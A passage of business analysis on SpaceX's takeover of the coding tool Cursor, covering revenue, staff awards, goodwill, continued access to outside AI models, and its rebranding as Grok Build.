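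The evidence on Cursor is encouraging but thin. Revenue of $608 million in less than seven weeks suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. But many businesses pay for a year at a time, so unhappy customers may not have been able to leave yet, and the period ended before SpaceX dropped the Cursor name. It is also unclear from revenue alone whether Cursor makes money after paying for outside models and computing.

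It is also too early to judge whether SpaceX can keep the staff. Truell was still there in December, and the $23.4 billion in awards gives others a strong reason to stay for now. Keeping them will be harder as those awards vest.

Cursor's assets minus its liabilities came to about $2.6 billion at the end of its fiscal year. That leaves nearly $40 billion of the $42.5 billion accounting price for goodwill and for assets such as technology and customer relationships. A large goodwill figure is normal when a company buys a young software business, so it would not mean that SpaceX overpaid. A later write-down of goodwill would be a much worse sign, because it would mean that SpaceX no longer expected to recover what it had paid.

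### Access to outside models

Many developers chose Cursor because they could use whichever model worked best. PitchBook considered this choice of models Cursor's strongest protection against competitors and expected SpaceX to end it by pushing customers toward Grok.

So far SpaceX has kept the choice open, and the main threat has come from a supplier. In August, OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It then extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Ehsan notes that SpaceX has not confirmed this and did not address it when it announced the new name. In early December the position was:

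- **Anthropic:** models still available
- **Google:** models still available
- **OpenAI:** models still available, but only temporarily

Truell said Cursor was "continuing to double down" on model choice, but that depends on other companies continuing to supply their models. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its models when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, but it kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX took over. Anthropic rents a great deal of computing from SpaceX and may have wanted to avoid a dispute. OpenAI has no publicly known contract comparable to Anthropic's.

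Losing OpenAI's models would matter to customers because GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Composer 2.5 on command-line work in May, and some companies will want to use the same model in all their tools. SpaceX could also steer customers toward Grok without removing any other model, by making Grok the default or charging less for it. It has a financial reason to do so, since it pays no outside supplier when a customer uses Grok.

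### What changed with the Grok Build name

SpaceX already had a coding tool called Grok Build, which ran in a terminal, a window where developers type commands. On 30 November it gave Cursor's desktop app the same name. For customers, the practical changes were fairly small:

| Part of the product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Desktop app | New name; the code editor, existing agent sessions and outside models stayed |
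| Terminal tool | Kept its interface, but now runs on Cursor's agent software and supports models from Anthropic, Google and open-model developers |
| Window for managing agents | Rewritten; SpaceX says it responds three times faster; in open testing |
| Slack, GitHub, Linear and Jira | From 7 December, teams must type @Build instead of @Cursor |
| Existing scripts | Continue to work |
| Prices and plans | No changes announced |

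SpaceX's post on X said it had rewritten the product "from scratch" and made it 3 to 10 times faster. According to 凤凰网, the rewrite actually covered the window for managing agents, which no longer depends on the internals of Visual Studio Code and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. A small team did the work in weeks, using Grok Build itself. The terminal tool can also import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started in Claude Code or Codex, so SpaceX is now trying to win users directly from two of its model suppliers.

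The change to the terminal tool is the clearest evidence of what SpaceX bought. Although SpaceX put its own brand on Cursor's editor, it used Cursor's agent software inside its own terminal tool, evidently because Cursor's was better. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) credits that software with making Cursor popular.

Ehsan warns, however, that developers who liked Cursor's neutrality may take the new Grok brand as a sign that they will be locked in, even if every outside model remains available. SpaceX gave up a name that developers knew and trusted in exchange for a single brand across its AI products. The third-quarter accounts can't show how customers reacted, because they end two months before the change.
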